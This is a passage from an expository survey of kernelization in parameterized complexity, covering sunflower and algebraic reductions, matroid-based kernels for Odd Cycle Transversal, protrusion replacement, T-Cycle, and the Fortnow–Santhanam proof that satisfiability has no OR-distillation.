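The case $d=3$ comes up in data cleaning. Suppose a program has compared the records in a customer list and marked some pairs as referring to the same person. If it matched A with B and B with C but not A with C, at least one of the three records is suspect. Deciding whether deleting $k$ records can remove every such triple is an instance of 3-Hitting Set. A long list may contain millions of these triples.

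### Sunflowers

A sunflower is a collection of sets in which every two sets share the same elements. These shared elements form the centre, and the rest of each set is a petal. For example, the sets $\{a,1,2\}$, $\{a,3,4\}$ and $\{a,5,6\}$ form a sunflower with centre $\{a\}$ and three petals. The centre may be empty, in which case the sets are disjoint.

Suppose the instance contains a sunflower with $k+1$ petals. A solution that misses the centre must hit every petal, which takes $k+1$ elements because the petals are disjoint. Every solution of size at most $k$ therefore hits the centre. The reduction rule replaces the $k+1$ sets with a single set, the centre, or answers no if the centre is empty. For $d=2$, a centre with one vertex is a vertex of degree above $k$, so this is Buss's rule again.

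Paul Erdős and Richard Rado proved in 1960 that any collection of more than $d!\,k^d$ different sets of size $d$ contains a sunflower with $k+1$ petals. The proof is by induction on $d$. For $d=1$, any $k+1$ of the sets are disjoint and form a sunflower with an empty centre. For larger $d$, we pick disjoint sets greedily until no more fit. If we get more than $k$, we have our sunflower. Otherwise, the sets we picked have at most $dk$ elements between them, and every set in the collection contains at least one of these elements. Some element $u$ therefore lies in more than

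$$\frac{d!\,k^d}{dk}=(d-1)!\,k^{d-1}$$

sets. If we remove $u$ from each of these, we get different sets of size $d-1$, which by induction contain a sunflower with $k+1$ petals. Putting $u$ back adds it to the centre. The proof is also a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the sunflower.

Once the rule no longer applies, at most $d!\,k^d$ sets of size $d$ remain. With $d=3$ and $k=10$, that is $6\cdot 1{,}000=6{,}000$ triples, however many the input had. The rule may also have created smaller sets, but by the same lemma at most 200 pairs and 10 single elements remain.

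A small change to the rule avoids creating new sets. Whenever we find a sunflower with $k+2$ petals, we delete one of its sets. The other $k+1$ still force every solution to hit the centre, so every solution also hits the deleted set. This leaves at most $6\cdot 11^3=7{,}986$ of the original triples, and any ten records that hit all of these also hit the deleted ones.

The bound is polynomial in $k$ only if $d$ is fixed. With $k=10$ and $d=20$, it is above $10^{38}$. If the sets may have any size, Hitting Set is W[1]-hard, so it presumably has no kernel. The algorithm also needs a list of the sets, and in some problems the sets to be hit are too numerous to list, such as all the cycles of a certain kind in a graph. For fixed $d$, however, the exponent is the best possible under the standard assumption.

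### Constraints as equations

Another way to shrink an instance is to discard constraints that follow from the others. In 1-in-3 satisfiability, an instance consists of $n$ variables and a list of triples, and exactly one variable in each triple must be true. This problem is NP-complete. If we write 1 for true and 0 for false, each constraint becomes a linear equation,

$$x+y+z=1.$$

Each equation's $n$ coefficients and right-hand side form a vector with $n+1$ coordinates. Gaussian elimination selects at most $n+1$ of these vectors such that every other one is a linear combination of them. The algorithm keeps the corresponding constraints and discards the rest. An assignment that satisfies the kept equations also satisfies all their linear combinations, so the answer stays the same. With 100 variables there can be 161,700 different triples, of which at most 101 remain.

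For example, take nine variables arranged in a three-by-three grid, with exactly one true variable required in each row and column. Adding the three row equations and subtracting two of the column equations gives the equation for the last column, so five of the constraints imply the sixth, which can be discarded. The multipliers used in this derivation are a certificate that the discarded constraint was redundant, and anyone can check it by adding up the equations.

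The same method works for polynomial equations. In not-all-equal satisfiability, each triple must contain both a true and a false variable, so the sum $s=x+y+z$ must be 1 or 2. This is the equation

$$(s-1)(s-2)=0,$$

which has degree 2. We treat each product of two variables as a coordinate of its own and again keep a basis. A hundred variables give 5,051 coordinates (4,950 products of two variables, 100 single variables and the constant), so at most 5,051 constraints remain. In general, equations of degree $d$ leave $O(n^d)$ constraints. Bart Jansen and Astrid Pieterse introduced this technique.

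The method does not help with ordinary clauses of three literals. The clause "$x$ or $y$ or $z$" fails for only one assignment, and for 0/1 values, every polynomial that is nonzero on that assignment and zero on the other seven is a multiple of $(1-x)(1-y)(1-z)$. This polynomial has degree 3, so the method leaves about $n^3$ clauses, no fewer than deleting duplicates would leave.

Hubie Chen, Jansen and Pieterse turned this observation into a dichotomy, restated in Haviv's *Kernelization Bounds for Constrained Coloring* (2026). It applies to every NP-hard satisfiability problem whose constraints each involve at most $r$ true-or-false variables. If some type of constraint on $r$ variables has exactly one falsifying assignment, the problem has no kernel of size $O(n^{r-\varepsilon})$ for any $\varepsilon>0$ under the standard assumption. Otherwise, a polynomial-time algorithm can reduce the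 number of constraints to $O(n^{r-1})$.

The second half has a short proof. For a falsifying assignment $u$, let $p_u$ be the product of factors $x_i$ and $1-x_i$ that equals 1 at $u$ and 0 at every other assignment. Its only term of degree $r$ is $\pm x_1x_2\cdots x_r$. If the constraint has a second falsifying assignment $v$, that term cancels in either $p_u+p_v$ or $p_u-p_v$. The resulting polynomial has degree at most $r-1$, is zero on every satisfying assignment and is nonzero at $u$. Together, these polynomials, one for each falsifying assignment, express the constraint.

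### More than two values

Less is known when variables can take three or more values, and colouring problems have motivated much of the research. Suppose we want to colour $n$ points so that no set in a given collection of $\ell$-element sets has only one colour. With two colours and $\ell\ge 3$, Jansen and Pieterse's method reduces the collection to $O(n^{\ell-1})$ sets. Haviv proves that, under the standard assumption, no compression of size $O(n^{\ell-\varepsilon})$ exists for three or more colours.

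The third colour matters because it makes it possible to encode a clause as a constraint. If one point of a set is restricted to red or blue and the others to red or green, the only forbidden colouring is all red, just as a clause has only one falsifying assignment. With two colours, all red and all blue are both forbidden, and the highest-degree terms of the two corresponding polynomials can cancel.

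Haviv's results also cover graphs that are nearly simple to colour. Suppose we have three colours for an ordinary graph colouring, where neighbours must get different colours, and a set $X$ of $k$ vertices that covers every edge. A vertex outside $X$ can get a colour unless its neighbours in $X$ use all three. We can therefore replace it by constraints on $X$ that forbid any three of its neighbours from all having different colours. This could produce about $k^3/6$ constraints.

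To thin them out, we need a polynomial that is nonzero exactly when three vertices have different colours. We can use the determinant of a three-by-three matrix that has a row for each vertex, with a 1 in the column of its colour and 0s elsewhere. If two vertices have the same colour, two rows are equal and the determinant is 0; otherwise it is 1 or −1. Each row adds up to 1, so adding the first two columns to the third makes every entry of the third column 1 without changing the determinant. The determinant then has degree 2 in the remaining entries, so $O(k^2)$ constraints suffice. Turning each of these constraints back into a vertex with three neighbours gives a graph with $O(k^2)$ vertices.

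If deleting $X$ instead leaves separate cliques of any size, the best previously known kernel for three colours had about $k^4$ vertices. Schalken found it in 2020 and asked whether a smaller one exists. Haviv reduces the number of vertices to $O(k^3)$ and shows that the exponent cannot be lower under the standard assumption. For four or more colours, Schalken's kernel was already essentially optimal.

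### Representative sets

Linear algebra can also improve on sunflowers. In the example of triples with $k=10$, we give each element a different number $a$ and the 13-coordinate vector $(1,a,a^2,\ldots,a^{12})$. Any 13 of these vectors are linearly independent. For a triple $A$ and a proposed solution $Y$ of ten elements, we write their 13 vectors side by side as a square matrix. Its determinant is zero if $Y$ hits $A$, because two columns are then equal, and nonzero otherwise, because the columns are then linearly independent.

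For a fixed $Y$, this determinant is a weighted sum of the three-by-three subdeterminants of $A$'s columns. There are $\binom{13}{3}=286$ of these, so we can describe each triple by a vector with 286 coordinates and keep only triples whose vectors form a basis for the span of all the vectors. If $Y$ misses a discarded triple, that triple's determinant is nonzero. It is also a linear combination of the determinants for the triples we kept, so at least one of those determinants is nonzero, and $Y$ misses the corresponding triple. (If a solution has fewer than ten elements, we can pad it to ten.) We therefore need at most 286 triples, compared with 6,000 from the sunflower lemma.

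The general form of this argument uses matroids. A matroid is a finite set together with a family of its subsets, called independent sets, that follow three rules of linear independence: the empty set is independent, every subset of an independent set is independent, and if one independent set is smaller than another, we can add some new element of the larger set to the smaller one and keep it independent. A matroid is linear if we can assign a vector to each element so that a set is independent exactly when its vectors are linearly independent.

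*Boundaried Kernelization via Representative Sets* (2025) credits the lemma to Dániel Marx and states it for a linear matroid whose largest independent sets have $r+s$ elements. Given a collection of independent sets of size $s$, $\binom{r+s}{s}$ of them are enough to represent the whole collection. This means that if any set in the collection is disjoint from a set $Y$ of at most $r$ elements and forms an independent set together with $Y$, the same is true of one of the representatives. In the example with triples, every set of up to 13 elements is independent, so only disjointness matters. Matroids that describe paths in a graph make the lemma useful for much harder problems.

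### Odd Cycle Transversal

A graph is bipartite if its vertices can be split into two sides so that every edge runs between them, which is possible exactly when the graph has no odd cycle. Odd Cycle Transversal asks whether deleting $k$ vertices can make a graph bipartite, so the deleted vertices must hit every odd cycle. Sunflowers don't help here, because a cycle can contain every vertex of the graph and there can be exponentially many cycles.

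Reed, Smith and Vetta showed in 2004 that the problem is FPT. Whether it had a polynomial kernel remained open until Kratsch and Wahlström gave a randomized one in *Compression via Matroids* (2011). Their algorithm works as follows on a graph with $n$ vertices.

1. If $k\le\log n$, solve the instance with an FPT algorithm. Its factor of $3^k$ is then polynomial in $n$.
2. Otherwise, use an approximation algorithm to find a set $X$ whose deletion makes the graph bipartite. If $X$ has more than $O(k^{1.5})$ vertices, no solution of size $k$ exists, so answer no.
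3. Split each vertex of $X$ into two copies, one attached to its neighbours on each side of the remaining bipartite graph.
4. Output $k$ and a matrix that encodes how many vertices it takes to separate any group of copies from any other.

This matrix determines the answer. For each vertex of $X$, we can delete it or assign its two copies to opposite groups in one of two ways. The smallest solution that agrees with these choices consists of the deleted vertices of $X$ and a smallest set of vertices that separates the two groups. Reed, Smith and Vetta's method tries every combination of choices, up to $3^{|X|}$ of them. The kernelization algorithm preserves the size of every cut that such a search would need, without trying any of the combinations.

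By Menger's theorem, the smallest number of vertices that separates two groups equals the largest number of vertex-disjoint paths between them. Given a fixed set of sources, a set of vertices is independent if disjoint paths lead from sources to all of its members. These independent sets form a linear matroid called a gammoid. The algorithm represents the gammoid by giving every vertex a vector, then keeps only the vectors for copies of vertices in $X$. The remaining matrix has $O(|X|)$ rows and columns, and its entries are numbers of $O(|X|)$ bits, so it takes about $|X|^3$, or $O(k^{4.5})$, bits in total.

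The output is an instance of a matrix problem, not a graph. Because the matrix problem is in NP and Odd Cycle Transversal is NP-complete, this instance can be translated back into a graph of polynomial size. Kratsch and Wahlström suggest that the matrix is the more practical output.

### What the randomness is for

Finding the vectors is the only step that needs randomness. The construction first turns the question about disjoint paths into one about matchings in a bipartite graph, then builds a matrix with a separate variable for each edge. The determinant of a square block has one term for each perfect matching between the block's rows and columns, and no two terms cancel, so the determinant is a nonzero polynomial exactly when such a matching exists.

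The algorithm substitutes random numbers for the variables. A nonzero polynomial can evaluate to zero at the chosen values, but this is unlikely if the range of values is large. For a graph with $n$ vertices, values of about $n+\log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits keep the chance of this happening for even one of the up to $2^n$ independent sets below $\varepsilon$.

An error in the matrix can make an independent set look dependent, but never the reverse. The matrix may therefore show too few disjoint paths, which makes a cut, and so a solution, look smaller than it is. This can turn a no-instance into a yes-instance, but a yes-instance stays a yes-instance, so a no answer is correct for the original graph. If the answer is yes, we can take the choices for $X$ that led to it and compute the corresponding cut in the original graph, which either produces a solution or reveals an error.

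A kernelization algorithm usually outputs a smaller instance rather than a yes or no answer, so we can't make it more reliable by running it several times and taking the majority answer, as we can with most randomized algorithms. We can combine the outputs of several runs into a single instance that is a yes-instance only if all of them are. Kratsch and Wahlström's compression already has a failure probability exponentially small in $k$.

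In later work, the same two researchers used representative sets to shrink the graph directly. Given two groups of terminals with at most $r$ vertices each, they look for a small set of vertices that contains a smallest cut between each subset of one group and each subset of the other. They turn each vertex into a triple with one entry in each of three matroids. Two of these are gammoids, which describe paths from the two groups, and in the third every set of up to $r$ vertices is independent. At most $r^3$ triples represent all the others, and they include every vertex that lies in all smallest cuts between some pair of subsets. If a vertex is not among them, the algorithm joins its in-neighbours directly to its out-neighbours and deletes it, which leaves the size of every smallest cut unchanged.

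### Removing the randomness

Nobody knows how to compute vectors that represent a gammoid in polynomial time without randomness. *Quasipolynomial-Time Deterministic Kernelization and (Gammoid) Representation* (Gurjar, Lokshtanov and colleagues, 2025) gives deterministic algorithms that produce outputs of polynomial size but take slightly more than polynomial time.

Koana and Kumabe's *A Deterministic Polynomial Kernel for Odd Cycle Transversal* (September 2026) announced a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm that produces a kernel with $O(k^{12})$ vertices and edges. The algorithm avoids having to find exact vectors by giving each element a block of $t$ vectors. The dimension of the span of a set's blocks, divided by $t$, equals the size of the set's largest independent subset up to a tiny error. The construction builds on a 2026 result by Abhranil Chatterjee and colleagues, a fast deterministic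 parallel algorithm for deciding whether a bipartite graph has a perfect matching.

These approximate vectors still give exact representatives. The algorithm goes through the triples and keeps each one whose blocks add at least $t^3/2$ to the dimension of the span of the blocks already kept. The total dimension is only slightly above $t^3r^3$, so it keeps at most $2r^3$ triples. If some triple in the collection extends $Y$, the algorithm keeps the first one that does. That triple adds at least $t^3/2$ to the dimension because all the triples before it contribute almost nothing in the directions that matter for $Y$.

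The exponent 12 builds up in three steps. A deterministic approximation algorithm gives a set $X$ of size $O(k^2)$, the cuts then need $O(k^6)$ vertices, and recording whether paths between pairs of these vertices have odd or even length takes $O(k^{12})$ edges. The randomized compression is much smaller.

Koana and Kumabe state that ChatGPT 6 Astra generated the proof of this theorem and helped draft the manuscript, and that they verified and revised both. If the proof is correct, the randomness is no longer necessary. The paper is a recent preprint, so other specialists have had little time to check it. *Quasi-polynomial-sized vertex multicut-mimicking networks and kernelization for Vertex Multiway Cut* (2026) already cites the result and draws consequences from it, but this is not an independent check.

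That paper studies Vertex Multiway Cut, which asks whether deleting $k$ vertices can separate $s$ given terminals from one another without deleting any terminal. Kratsch and Wahlström's matroid method gives a kernel with $O(k^{s+1})$ vertices, which is polynomial only if $s$ is fixed. The new paper gives a deterministic kernel of size $k^{O(\log k)}$ for any number of terminals, but nobody knows whether a polynomial kernel exists.

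### Replacing tree-like parts of a graph

If a large part of a graph affects the rest only through a few vertices, we can replace it with a smaller part that has the same effect. For example, in Vertex Cover, suppose the part is attached at a single vertex $b$. Let $p$ be the number of vertices the cover needs inside the part if the cover contains $b$, and $q$ the number if it doesn't.

If $q=p$, the part gives no reason to choose $b$, so we delete the part and lower the budget by $p$. If $q>p$, adding $b$ to the cover uses one vertex and saves at least one inside the part, so some smallest cover contains $b$. A single leaf attached to $b$ has the same effect, so we replace the part with a leaf and again lower the budget by $p$. For a path of 1,000 vertices hanging from $b$, $p$ and $q$ are both 500, so we delete the whole path. For a path of 999 vertices, $p=499$ and $q=500$, so we replace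 the path with one leaf.

For larger boundaries, we need a table of the optimal value for each way a solution can behave on the boundary. This table is easy to compute if the part has small treewidth, the usual measure of how closely a graph resembles a tree. A graph has treewidth at most $w$ if we can arrange groups of at most $w+1$ vertices, called bags, in a tree so that the two ends of every edge share a bag and the bags containing any given vertex form a connected part of the tree. Trees with at least one edge have treewidth 1. A protrusion is a part of a graph with constant treewidth and a boundary of constant size.

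An algorithm can compute the table of a protrusion by processing the bags from the leaves of the tree upwards. Two protrusions whose tables differ only by a constant are interchangeable in every graph, if we adjust the budget by that constant. For many problems, a boundary of fixed size allows only finitely many kinds of table, so one small protrusion of each kind can replace all others of that kind, however large.

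This replacement step is the same for many problems, although each has its own tables and set of small replacements. Fedor Fomin and colleagues used it in 2012 to obtain polynomial kernels for a family of deletion problems. One is to decide whether deleting $k$ vertices can leave a graph of treewidth at most $\eta$, for a constant $\eta$. This is Vertex Cover for $\eta=0$ and Feedback Vertex Set for $\eta=1$. But the exponent in their bound grows with $\eta$, and the proof does not determine some of the constants.

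### When the exponent stays fixed

Whether the same exponent works for every $\eta$ depends on how we measure resemblance to a tree. *Where Treewidth and Pathwidth Diverge* (Ghazy, Greilhuber and colleagues, 2026) compares three such measures.

For treewidth, the exponent must grow with $\eta$. Archontia Giannopoulou and colleagues proved in 2017 that, under the standard assumption and for $\eta\ge 2$, the kernel size cannot be substantially below $c^{(\eta+1)/2}$, where $c$ is the size of the graph's smallest vertex cover. For treedepth, they found a kernel with $O(k^6)$ vertices for every $\eta$. A graph has small treedepth if we can place its vertices in a shallow rooted forest so that every edge joins a vertex to one of its ancestors.

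Pathwidth lies between these two measures. It is defined like treewidth, except that the bags must form a path. Ghazy and colleagues show that when the parameter is the size of a given vertex cover $M$, there is a kernel with $O(|M|^3)$ vertices, where only the constant factor depends on $\eta$. The exponent therefore does not grow with $\eta$ as it does for treewidth, even though pathwidth and treewidth usually behave alike in algorithms.

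For each vertex and each pair of vertices in $M$, the algorithm marks up to $2|M|(\eta+2)+1$ vertices outside $M$ that are adjacent to that vertex or to both members of that pair. It then deletes the unmarked vertices outside $M$. With $|M|=10$ and $\eta=2$, at most 8,100 vertices outside $M$ remain.

To see why this is safe, suppose a solution for the reduced graph leaves two neighbours of a deleted vertex in place. These two have so many marked common neighbours that they must share a bag. The same holds for every pair of remaining neighbours, so some bag contains them all. Along the path of bags, every bag between the point where the last neighbour appears and the point where the first one disappears contains all of them. The two neighbours that determine this stretch also have many marked common neighbours, at least one of which appears in a bag within it. Copying such a bag and replacing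 the marked vertex with the deleted one gives a bag of no greater size. In a tree of bags, the region that contains all the neighbours can have many ends, so a single pair no longer determines it.

For more general graphs, Ghazy and colleagues start with a set $M$ whose deletion leaves a graph of small pathwidth. They bound the number of connected pieces that remain, again with a fixed exponent, but can bound the size of a piece only in certain cases, such as when its treedepth is bounded. In those cases they get a kernel with $O(|M|^{60})$ vertices. They conjecture that a fixed exponent is also possible when the parameter is just the number $k$ of deleted vertices.

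### T-Cycle and an output that is not a graph

T-Cycle is the problem of deciding whether a graph with $k$ marked vertices has a cycle that passes through all of them without visiting any vertex twice. Magnus Wahlström found a compression of size $O(k^3)$ whose output is an instance of an algebraic problem. Nobody knows whether that problem is in NP, so the translation back to a graph that worked for Odd Cycle Transversal isn't available.

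According to Gahlawat, Rathod and Zehavi's *(Almost-)Optimal FPT Algorithm and Kernel for T-CYCLE on Planar Graphs* (2025), T-Cycle is the only natural problem with a known polynomial compression but no known polynomial kernel. The compression produces a small algebraic instance with the same answer as the graph, but no one knows a short certificate for a yes answer to that instance. The obvious certificate for the original question is the cycle itself, which may pass through every vertex of the graph even if $k$ is small. With a polynomial kernel, a cycle in the kernel would be a certificate whose length depends only on $k$, although checking it would require rerunning the kernelization on the full graph.

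Gahlawat and colleagues give a kernel of size $k\log^{O(1)}k$ for planar graphs, which we can draw without crossing edges. This is close to the best possible, since a kernel that always had size below $k$ would imply P = NP by the one-bit argument.

Their algorithm looks for many cycles nested inside one another with no marked vertex among or within them. If the instance has a solution, it has one that goes no more than $O(\log k)$ cycles deep into such a nest. Any vertex further inside is irrelevant, so the algorithm can delete it. When no deep nests remain, the algorithm can find $O(k\log k)$ vertices whose removal leaves a graph of treewidth $O(\log k)$.

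The rest of the graph then splits into about $k\log^2k$ parts that behave like protrusions, except that their treewidth and boundary size are $O(\log k)$ instead of constant. The algorithm repeats the procedure inside each part, which reduces both measures to $O(\log\log k)$. By an earlier theorem, each of these smaller parts has an equivalent replacement of size polynomial in $\log\log k$. The replacement must allow exactly the same pairings of boundary vertices by disjoint paths as the original part. There are few enough graphs of this size that the algorithm can generate and test them all.

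Gahlawat and colleagues believe parts of this approach might carry over to general graphs, where it is still open whether T-Cycle has a polynomial kernel.

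## Why many formulas cannot be merged into one short OR

None of the constructions described so far gives a polynomial kernel for $k$-Path or for satisfiability when the parameter is the number of variables. In both cases, the obstacle is the question of whether a fast algorithm can merge a long list of formulas into one short string that still determines whether at least one of them is satisfiable.

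### What an OR-distillation would do

Take a list of $t$ formulas, each at most $n$ bits long. An OR-distillation of satisfiability is an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the total length of the list and outputs a single string $y$ such that

- $y$ is a yes-instance if and only if at least one formula in the list is satisfiable;
- the length of $y$ is at most a fixed polynomial in $n$, however large $t$ is.

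Joining the formulas with "or" meets the first condition, but the result has about $tn$ bits. If the polynomial in the second condition is $n^2$, then a list of 100-bit formulas must shrink to at most 10,000 bits, whether it contains 20,000 formulas or 20 million.

Bodlaender, Downey and colleagues defined distillation for any problem and required the output to be an instance of the same problem. They conjectured that no NP-complete problem has a distillation. NP-complete problems translate into one another in polynomial time, so either all of them have an OR-distillation or none does. Harnik and Naor had asked a similar question earlier but allowed the output to be an instance of any problem. *Kernelization Lower Bounds By Cross-Composition* (Bodlaender, Jansen and Kratsch, 2012) calls this version a weak distillation into a target language, where a language is the set of a problem's yes-instances.

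The conjecture came from the intuition that a small instance cannot hold so much information. That intuition does not prove the conjecture, because the output has to preserve only one bit, the answer. An algorithm with unlimited time could solve every formula and output that bit, and if P = NP, a fast algorithm could do the same. A proof that no distillation exists therefore has to use the time limit and an assumption at least as strong as P ≠ NP.

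Lipton's *In Praise Of Chalk Talks* (2013) describes the task as a phone call. Bob has a long list of hard formulas, each $n$ bits long, and needs to know whether any of them is satisfiable. He can call an alien who can solve any problem, even an undecidable one, but the line carries only $n^2$ bits. Bob could send one formula from his list, but he would then learn only about that formula.

### The theorem and its proof

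Fortnow and Santhanam (2011), in *Infeasibility of instance compression and succinct PCPs for NP*, proved that if satisfiability has an OR-distillation into any target language, however hard, then NP ⊆ coNP/poly. Under the standard assumption that NP ⊄ coNP/poly, no such distillation exists.

For the proof, suppose that $f$ is such a distillation and $L$ is its target language. Given formulas of at most $n$ bits each, $f$ outputs at most $m$ bits, where $m$ is a polynomial in $n$ that does not depend on $t$. We are therefore free to choose $t$ after we know $m$, and we choose

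$$t=m+1.$$

Below, a tuple is an ordered list of $t$ formulas, possibly with repeats, each at most $n$ bits long. We call a string $y$ outside $L$ a witness for a formula $\varphi$ if $f$ maps some tuple containing $\varphi$ to $y$.

A satisfiable formula has no witness, because $f$ maps every tuple that contains it into $L$. An unsatisfiable formula always has one, because $f$ must map the tuple of $t$ copies of the formula to a string outside $L$. A few witnesses are enough for all the unsatisfiable formulas. If each formula needed its own, witnesses would be useless, since there can be exponentially many unsatisfiable formulas.

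To see this, let $A$ be any nonempty set of unsatisfiable formulas of at most $n$ bits. We can form $|A|^t$ tuples from $A$, and $f$ maps each of them to a string outside $L$ with at most $m$ bits. There are fewer than $2^{m+1}=2^t$ strings of that length, so some string $y$ receives more than

$$\frac{|A|^t}{2^t}=\left(\frac{|A|}{2}\right)^t$$

tuples. Let $w$ be the number of different formulas that occur in these tuples. Since $w$ formulas form only $w^t$ tuples, $w^t$ is greater than $(|A|/2)^t$, and so $w$ is greater than $|A|/2$. The string $y$ is thus a witness for more than half of $A$.

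The smallest case is $m=1$ and $t=2$. There are three strings of at most one bit (the empty string, 0 and 1). Four unsatisfiable formulas form 16 ordered pairs, so at least six pairs map to the same string. Two formulas form only four pairs, so at least three of the four formulas occur in those six.

Let $A$ be the set of all unsatisfiable formulas of at most $n$ bits, of which there are fewer than $2^{n+1}$. We pick a string that witnesses more than half of them, remove the formulas it witnesses, and repeat with the rest until none remain, which takes at most $n+1$ rounds. The strings we picked serve as the advice, since they depend only on $n$.

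A certificate that a formula $\varphi$ is unsatisfiable is a tuple that contains $\varphi$ and that $f$ maps to one of the advice strings. To check it, we confirm that $\varphi$ is in the tuple, run $f$ on the tuple, and check that the output is one of the advice strings.

Every unsatisfiable formula has such a certificate, because some round removed it from $A$, and each round removes only formulas that occur in a tuple that $f$ maps to that round's advice string. No satisfiable formula has one, because $f$ maps every tuple containing a satisfiable formula into $L$, and all the advice strings lie outside $L$.

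The certificate has at most $tn$ bits and the advice has at most $(n+1)m$ bits. Both are polynomial in $n$, and $f$ runs in polynomial time, so unsatisfiability is in NP/poly. Every problem in coNP reduces to unsatisfiability, so coNP ⊆ NP/poly, which is widely assumed to be false. By Yap's theorem, this containment would collapse the polynomial hierarchy to its third level.

### The proof in numbers

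With $n=100$ and $m=10{,}000$, we take tuples of 10,001 formulas. Each tuple has up to 1,000,100 bits, which $f$ reduces to one percent of that length. There may be close to $2^{101}$ unsatisfiable formulas, but at most 101 advice strings cover them all. Together these strings take up about a million bits, as does each certificate.

No one would check a 100-bit formula this way, because it has few enough variables to try every assignment. As formulas get longer, the number of assignments grows exponentially, while the advice and certificates grow only polynomially. The theorem is asymptotic, so it doesn't rule out anything for a single fixed $n$.

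Finding the advice would require knowing which formulas are unsatisfiable and which strings lie outside $L$. That may be impossible if $L$ is undecidable, but the definition of NP/poly requires only that suitable advice exists. The checker never has to decide whether a string belongs to $L$, so the theorem holds for every target language. The function $f$ must run in polynomial time only because the checker has to run it. The counting works for any function with short outputs, including the one that solves all the formulas and prints the answer.

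Like a kernel, the short string for a particular list need not reveal the answer. But a huge number of lists must share each output, so one string known to lie outside $L$ shows that every formula in those lists is unsatisfiable. A sufficiently strong method of shrinking lists would therefore supply short proofs of unsatisfiability, and complexity theorists doubt that such proofs exist.

### How long the list has to be

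In *Complexity with Rod*, Fortnow recounts that the proof came out of a mistake in an e-mail. In March 2007 Downey asked him whether the conjecture about distillation followed from any classical assumption. Downey accidentally wrote that the output could be no longer than the longest formula in the list.

Under that condition, a tuple of unsatisfiable formulas leads to another short no-instance of the same problem. If there are $N$ short no-instances, they form $N^r$ tuples of $r$ entries, and at least $N^{r-1}$ of these tuples lead to the same no-instance. The formulas in those tuples make up at least a fraction $N^{-1/r}$ of the total, which is one half when $r=\log_2 N$. Fortnow discussed the question with Santhanam while visiting him in Toronto and sent this argument back.

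Downey then corrected the typo in the condition, which should have allowed the output to be polynomially longer than the longest formula. This broke the proof, because the outputs no longer belonged to the set being counted. Fortnow and Santhanam found that the same argument works if the tuple has at least as many entries as the output has bits. Fortnow thinks they might never have found the proof without the typo.

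The general form of the count shows how much compression the argument excludes. If $f$ maps tuples of $t$ formulas to at most $m$ bits, some output witnesses at least a fraction

$$2^{-(m+1)/t}$$

of any set of unsatisfiable formulas. When the output has about as many bits as the tuple has formulas, this is around one half. When $f$ merely joins the formulas with "or", the output has about $n$ bits per formula and the fraction falls to about $2^{-n}$, so the proof would need exponentially many advice strings.

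Between these two cases, the proof still works if the fraction is at least one over a polynomial. Suppose $m=C\,t\log_2 t$ for a constant $C$, where $t$ is some fixed polynomial in $n$. The fraction is then about $t^{-C}$, so roughly $n\,t^C$ rounds are enough to remove every formula, which is more than $n+1$ but still polynomial. Drucker points out that this stronger limit follows from Fortnow and Santhanam's technique, although their paper does not state it.

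With $n=100$, $t=10{,}001$ and $C=1$, the output can have about 133,000 bits, or 13 percent of the original list's length. One output then witnesses about one in 10,000 of the remaining formulas, and the advice grows from 101 strings to about 700,000.

The standard assumption also rules out outputs that grow with the list, but more slowly. If $f$ outputs at most $t^{1-\varepsilon}n^c$ bits for some $\varepsilon>0$, we can choose $t\ge n^{c/\varepsilon}$, which makes the output at most $t$ bits long. *Polynomial Turing Kernels for Clique with an Optimal Number of Queries* (2021) extends this result to algorithms that make several queries instead of producing one output, provided that the total length of the queries is at most $t^{1-\varepsilon}$ times a polynomial in $n$. Its proof uses more complicated advice.

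The argument does not rule out an algorithm that only halves the total length of the list. The output would have about $n/2$ bits per formula, and one output might serve as a witness for only a $2^{-n/2}$ fraction of the formulas.

### Which randomized algorithms the proof covers

Errors in Harnik and Naor's sums modulo a prime and in Kratsch and Wahlström's matrix can only turn a no-instance into a yes-instance.

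The proof extends to randomized distillations of this kind. For every tuple of unsatisfiable formulas, at least one choice of random bits gives an output outside $L$. We fix one such choice for each tuple and count the outputs as before. The certificate now consists of the tuple and its random bits. A satisfiable formula still has no certificate, because any tuple containing it gives an output in $L$ for every choice of random bits. Dell (2014), in *AND-compression of NP-complete problems*, notes that any success probability above zero is enough. Harnik and Naor credit Chen and Müller with noticing that the theorem covers one-sided error.

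Drucker lists two other kinds of randomized algorithm that the technique covers, both of which may err in either direction. In the first, the probability of error is exponentially small in the length of the whole list. If this probability is smaller than one divided by the number of possible lists, at least one choice of random bits works for every list, and we can include that choice in the advice.

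The second kind uses only $O(\log n)$ random bits, so there are only polynomially many possible random strings. We can run the algorithm on all of them and concatenate the outputs. The result still has length polynomial in $n$, and we can define a new target language that contains it exactly when most of the outputs belong to $L$. This gives a deterministic distillation, to which the original proof applies.

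The argument does not cover algorithms that use many random bits and err in both directions with probability, say, one third. Repeating such an algorithm and taking the majority reduces the error by roughly a constant factor per run. But there can be about $2^{tn}$ lists, so we would need on the order of $tn$ runs before one choice of random bits could work for all of them, and the combined outputs would then be longer than the original list. Two-sided error and the corresponding question for AND remained open until Drucker settled both in 2012.

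### Satisfiability with few variables

The limit on merging formulas carries over directly to satisfiability when the parameter is the number of variables. A formula of at most $n$ bits has at most $n$ variables, and we can rename them so that every formula in the list uses the same $x_1,\ldots,x_n$. Joining the formulas with "or" gives one long formula that is satisfiable exactly when at least one formula in the list is. Sharing the variables does no harm, because an assignment only has to satisfy one of the formulas. (With "and", it would have to satisfy all of them at once, and two formulas that are each satisfiable might need opposite values for $x_1$.)

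The long formula still has only $n$ variables, however many formulas went into it. A compression to size polynomial in the number of variables would therefore shrink the whole list to size polynomial in $n$, which is an OR-distillation.

Harnik and Naor's original question concerned formulas in clause form, which require every clause in a list to be true. An OR of several such formulas does not have this form, but a few extra variables solve the problem. Suppose that the list has $t=2^b$ formulas, numbered in binary. We add $b$ selector variables, whose values spell out the number of one formula. To each clause of formula $i$ we add $b$ literals that are all false when the selectors spell $i$, and at least one of which is true otherwise. For example, the clause "$x_1$ or $x_2$" in formula number 01 becomes

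$$x_1 \text{ or } x_2 \text{ or } s_1 \text{ or not } s_2.$$

If $s_1$ is false and $s_2$ is true, both new literals are false, so $x_1$ or $x_2$ must be true. For any other setting of the selectors, the clause is already true. The combined formula is therefore satisfiable exactly when some setting of the selectors selects a satisfiable formula.

For 10,001 formulas with 100 variables, we can repeat some of them to bring the list up to $2^{14}=16{,}384$, and the combined formula has 114 variables. In general, if the list has $t$ formulas with $n$ variables, the combined formula has $n+\log_2 t$ variables. The compressed size now depends slightly on $t$, but a polynomial in $n+\log_2 t$ is still smaller than $t$ once $t$ is a large enough polynomial in $n$.

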